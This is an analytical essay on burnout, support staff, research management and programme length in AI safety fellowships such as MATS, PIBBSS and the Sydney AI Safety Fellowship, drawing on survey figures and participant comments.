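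It is hard to tell how complete the separation is. MATS considered it essential in summer 2023, but called for it only "when appropriate" in the review of the following winter. Some exceptions are inevitable, for instance if a fellow is in danger. The 2026 advertisements require managers to be comfortable with confidential information, but also to work with research managers, who are in regular contact with mentors. The London manager answers partly to the London Director, and if the director has a say in extensions, the separation depends on the manager's discretion. A fellow can find out by asking the manager what they pass on and to whom.

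### Large benefits for a few fellows

MATS asked two cohorts how much this support had helped them.

| | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 60 | 63 |
| Length of main programme | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Met the community manager just once | about half | 67% |
| Productive hours gained, median | 0 | 0 |
| Productive hours gained, total | 202 | 170 |
| Gain in mental health or wellbeing, median | 2% | 5% |

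A median of zero means only that the fellow in the middle gained no hours. If all 56 fellows who completed the final survey in winter 2023-24 answered this question and none reported a loss, at least 29 must have reported no gain. The 170 hours then went to at most 27 people, an average of more than six hours each. If only ten people benefited, they gained an average of 17 hours, or about two working days.

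Use of the service was just as uneven. In summer 2023, nine people, about 15% of fellows, accounted for most of the meetings. That seems reasonable, since most people need the service only in a bad week. One winter fellow credited the manager with "noticing I was overworked and telling me to take a break", and another got suggestions and support while feeling burnt out. The median could be zero even if such help mattered a great deal to the people who got it.

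The wellbeing figures are harder to interpret. In winter 2023-24, the median fellow reported a 5% improvement, even though the median gain in working time was zero and most fellows met the manager only once. Several who never used the service wrote that they liked knowing it was there, so the improvement may be real. But nobody defined what 5% more wellbeing means. One fellow in the summer cohort reported an increase of 1,000%, which MATS left out of its graphs. The rise from 2% to 5% is too small and too poorly defined to show that the service got better.

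These estimates also can't show that community managers prevent burnout. They depend on fellows guessing how they would have felt without the support, and people may overestimate how much someone who was kind to them helped. Comparing fellows who used the service with those who didn't wouldn't help much, because people go to a community manager when they are struggling. The support could therefore appear to make them worse.

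A fair test would give extra support to some fellows, chosen at random. If one fellow in ten burns out without the support and it halves that rate, a trial would need about 860 fellows, half of them with the support, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. MATS says it has trained just over 630 people since 2021. A trial could use far fewer fellows if it scored each one's exhaustion on a scale instead of counting cases of burnout.

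In winter 2023-24, MATS also held an optional workshop on preventing and managing burnout. Three fellows praised it when asked how community support had helped them, including one who took part mostly remotely and found the material useful. Rocket Drew ran the workshop and was also the main author of the review that reported this praise. A workshop seems well worth an afternoon because it can teach a whole cohort what exhaustion looks like. But three favourable comments are very little evidence, and learning to recognise exhaustion does not extend a fellow's deadline.

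### From optional coaching to weekly check-ins

Until late 2023, MATS relied on coaching that fellows had to request. In summer 2023, 49 of the 60 fellows booked at least one session, but ten people used half of the hours. The coaches kept these conversations confidential from mentors. This protected fellows but meant that a mentor might not hear that a project was in trouble, and MATS came to suspect that the confidentiality was too strict.

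That autumn it tried a different system with the fellows of one mentor, Ethan Perez. A research manager met each of them every week, whether or not anything was wrong. The manager asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, what computing the fellow needed and whether they had any feedback for Perez. Perez got a weekly report and thought the notes added almost all the value of individual check-ins.

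MATS made research management its main form of coaching that winter. In the final survey, 92% of respondents had met a research manager at least once. The median fellow estimated that the meetings had added 10 productive hours over the ten weeks and increased what they accomplished by 10%. The averages were higher, at 21 hours and 14%, because some fellows reported much larger gains than others.

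Ten hours is only 2.5% of a 400-hour programme. If the 10% is right, most of it must have come from using time better, for example by dropping a failing experiment sooner. Both figures are guesses, though, and fellows valued the help fairly modestly. When MATS asked fellows how large a grant would be worth as much to them as all their research management meetings, the median answer was $1,000, less than a week's stipend.

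The gain per person had hardly changed. Users of the old coaching had reported a median gain of 8 hours and an average of 22 over eight weeks. The main advantage of regular meetings is probably that they reach fellows who would never have booked a session. In a MATS recruitment post, senior research manager Daniel Filan gave a higher average of 18% more work done, though he thought it "plausible but not obvious" that such numbers can be taken at face value.

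More productive hours don't necessarily mean less strain, since a fellow can gain ten hours by wasting less time or by working later. Individual comments are better evidence on strain. One winter fellow wrote that talking to the research manager "helped me avoid getting more burned-out", and another realised in such conversations that they were almost constantly short of sleep. A former fellow who replied to the recruitment post could imagine having been much more miserable for long periods without a research manager.

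These comments are plausible because research managers can often get something changed. One mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones after a research manager passed on fellows' feedback. Another mentor heard about small problems early enough to deal with them at the next meeting. A community manager can comfort a fellow whose project is too big, but a research manager is better placed to persuade the mentor to shrink it.

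The disadvantage is that the mentor learns more about the fellow. One mentor valued these updates as a check on "anything [my scholar] doesn't say directly to me". MATS planned to share information only with the fellow's consent, but a newcomer may find it awkward to refuse. A fellow might reasonably tell the research manager about a failed experiment but tell only the community manager how badly they took it.

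MATS could also relieve pressure by asking less of fellows. In winter 2023-24, it ran seven weekly discussions of AI strategy, which fellows attended unless they opted out. One fellow complained that each took about half a day, including the reading, and that this became much harder as deadlines approached. At that rate, all seven would have taken about 28 hours, nearly three times as many as the median fellow gained from research management. More than half the fellows wanted fewer discussions, and MATS decided to make them opt-in. It had already cut its seminars from 23 in summer 2023 to 12.

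### What four more months did

The extension that ran from April to July 2024 is the best-documented example of giving fellows more time. None of its 36 fellows dropped out, and almost all had applied because they were excited to continue their research. According to MATS, they generally felt that they had only begun to build momentum during the ten-week main programme and were far from publishable results. About 75% later published a paper, a blog post or code.

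This is good evidence that ten weeks is too short to finish most projects. It doesn't show that ten weeks is too short to be healthy, because a fellow can leave a project unfinished and still be well. But fellows who expect to finish, and blame themselves when they don't, would benefit from knowing how common it is not to finish.

Most fellows liked having fewer events and commitments in the extension. Fellows were evenly split on whether their output fell short of, met or exceeded their goals. Some felt isolated or missed the energy of the main programme, which may help explain why some had trouble with motivation. Mentors were less involved, which is partly why fellows found research managers more helpful than before. The extension's problems were nearly the opposite of those in Berkeley, where fellows could hardly get away from one another.

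Alumni advised later fellows to treat the extension as "a marathon rather than a sprint". They also recommended planning a work schedule before it starts, preparing for an absent mentor, and not isolating themselves to be more productive. This advice suggests the pace of the main programme is hard to sustain for four months, let alone twelve.

Most of the 16 people who answered the survey near the end worked from the London office, but nearly half of the whole group worked remotely, so the survey may well have understated how isolated people felt.

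### Relief now, job search later

The extension eases the pressure on fellows' research but mostly postpones the pressure to find a job. A fellow who expects another six months can treat a failed experiment in week eight as a recoverable setback, even if they have little to show at the symposium.

Fellows get that relief only if they are accepted into the extension, which used to take more work. In 2024, most needed money from an outside funder as well as their mentor's endorsement. During or soon after the main programme, 42 fellows applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable grantmaker, and 30 were funded.

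The terms are now easier because MATS arranges funding for fellows' stipends, housing and computing. The extension is also longer than the four to six months MATS first advertised for the early-2026 cohort. Sparing fellows a separate grant application may well reduce strain more than an extra conversation with support staff would. But the mentor's endorsement still matters, so fellows still have a reason to hide their problems.

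The extension does less to reduce the strain that comes afterwards. After finding that three of the 18 alumni of the 2024 extension who replied were unemployed, MATS called lacking funding and a professional environment a high risk to a person's wellbeing. Another third of the 18 were doing independent research, which often depends on one grant after another. The 18 alumni who didn't reply may have done better or worse, but even if all of them had found work, 8% of the 36 alumni would have been unemployed.

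Fellows had expected this. Near the end of the extension, their median certainty about their career plans was 6.5 out of 10. Most worried about competition for jobs and whether they had enough technical experience, and between 30% and 50% raised concerns about funding and stability. Fewer mentioned work-life balance. This fits the argument that, towards the end of the extension, job insecurity matters more than long hours.

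Postponing the job search can still be worthwhile, because a fellow with a published paper and a year's experience should find it easier to get hired, but much depends on how the fellow uses the time. A fellow who spends one afternoon a week on job applications from the sixth month of a twelve-month extension would probably end up much better off. Working 60-hour weeks on a single project for the whole twelve months would give burnout longer to develop and delay the job search until the money was about to run out.

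MATS offers its longest format to people who already have experience. In August 2026, it opened applications for a Residency of 6 to 24 months, followed by four to eight weeks of support for moving to the next job or project. The Residency will take up to 30 researchers a year. One track is open to MATS alumni who can't yet join a leading AI company, but it excludes people who are new to research. Newcomers arguably need the transition support more, since they have fewer contacts and less published work.

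### Other ways to pace a fellowship

PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, pairs researchers from other fields with AI safety mentors for three months. In 2023, fellows worked remotely for the first half and then spent six weeks together in Prague. Nora and Dusan (2024), who ran that round, had fellows submit project reports at the start, middle and end, and believed the reports helped fellows structure their work and produce more.

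A half-remote fellowship gives people time with their usual friends and routines, but PIBBSS switched from that format to three months fully in residence in London in 2024. The organisers thought the weeks together were very valuable. Fellows praised the atmosphere of "having lots of people working intensely on interesting things". They were typically at PhD level or above, so newcomers might find the same atmosphere harder to handle.

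PIBBSS cut the closing retreat from its 2024 round to save money, and afterwards concluded that a clean ending was more valuable than it had expected. Feedback also pointed to a need for better cohesion among fellows and more structured support after the programme. A few days' retreat might help MATS fellows too, particularly those who would otherwise spend the two weeks before the extension catching up on experiments.

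The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship is much slower. In 2026 it ran in-person activities on up to two days a week for seven weeks, with only Saturday compulsory, followed by three weeks of support for finishing projects and planning what to do next. Fellows spent 5 to 10 hours a week on a project, or 35 to 70 hours over the seven weeks. A MATS fellow does that much research in less than two weeks, so the Sydney fellowship can't provide as much research practice.

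Sydney's organisers also try to ease career pressure. They call speeding up careers "merely secondary" to helping fellows work out where they can contribute, and advise people who want prestige or rapid career progress to consider other programs. Three of the five fellows in their first in-person round now work in AI safety, though the organisers warn that the field has become much more competitive since.

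A part-time fellowship can still mean a long week. The Sydney programme provides no stipend or accommodation, so many fellows would need another source of income. It takes about 11 to 16 hours a week, excluding lunches. A fellow with a 40-hour job would therefore work about 51 to 56 hours in total, close to the lower estimate for MATS in early 2026.
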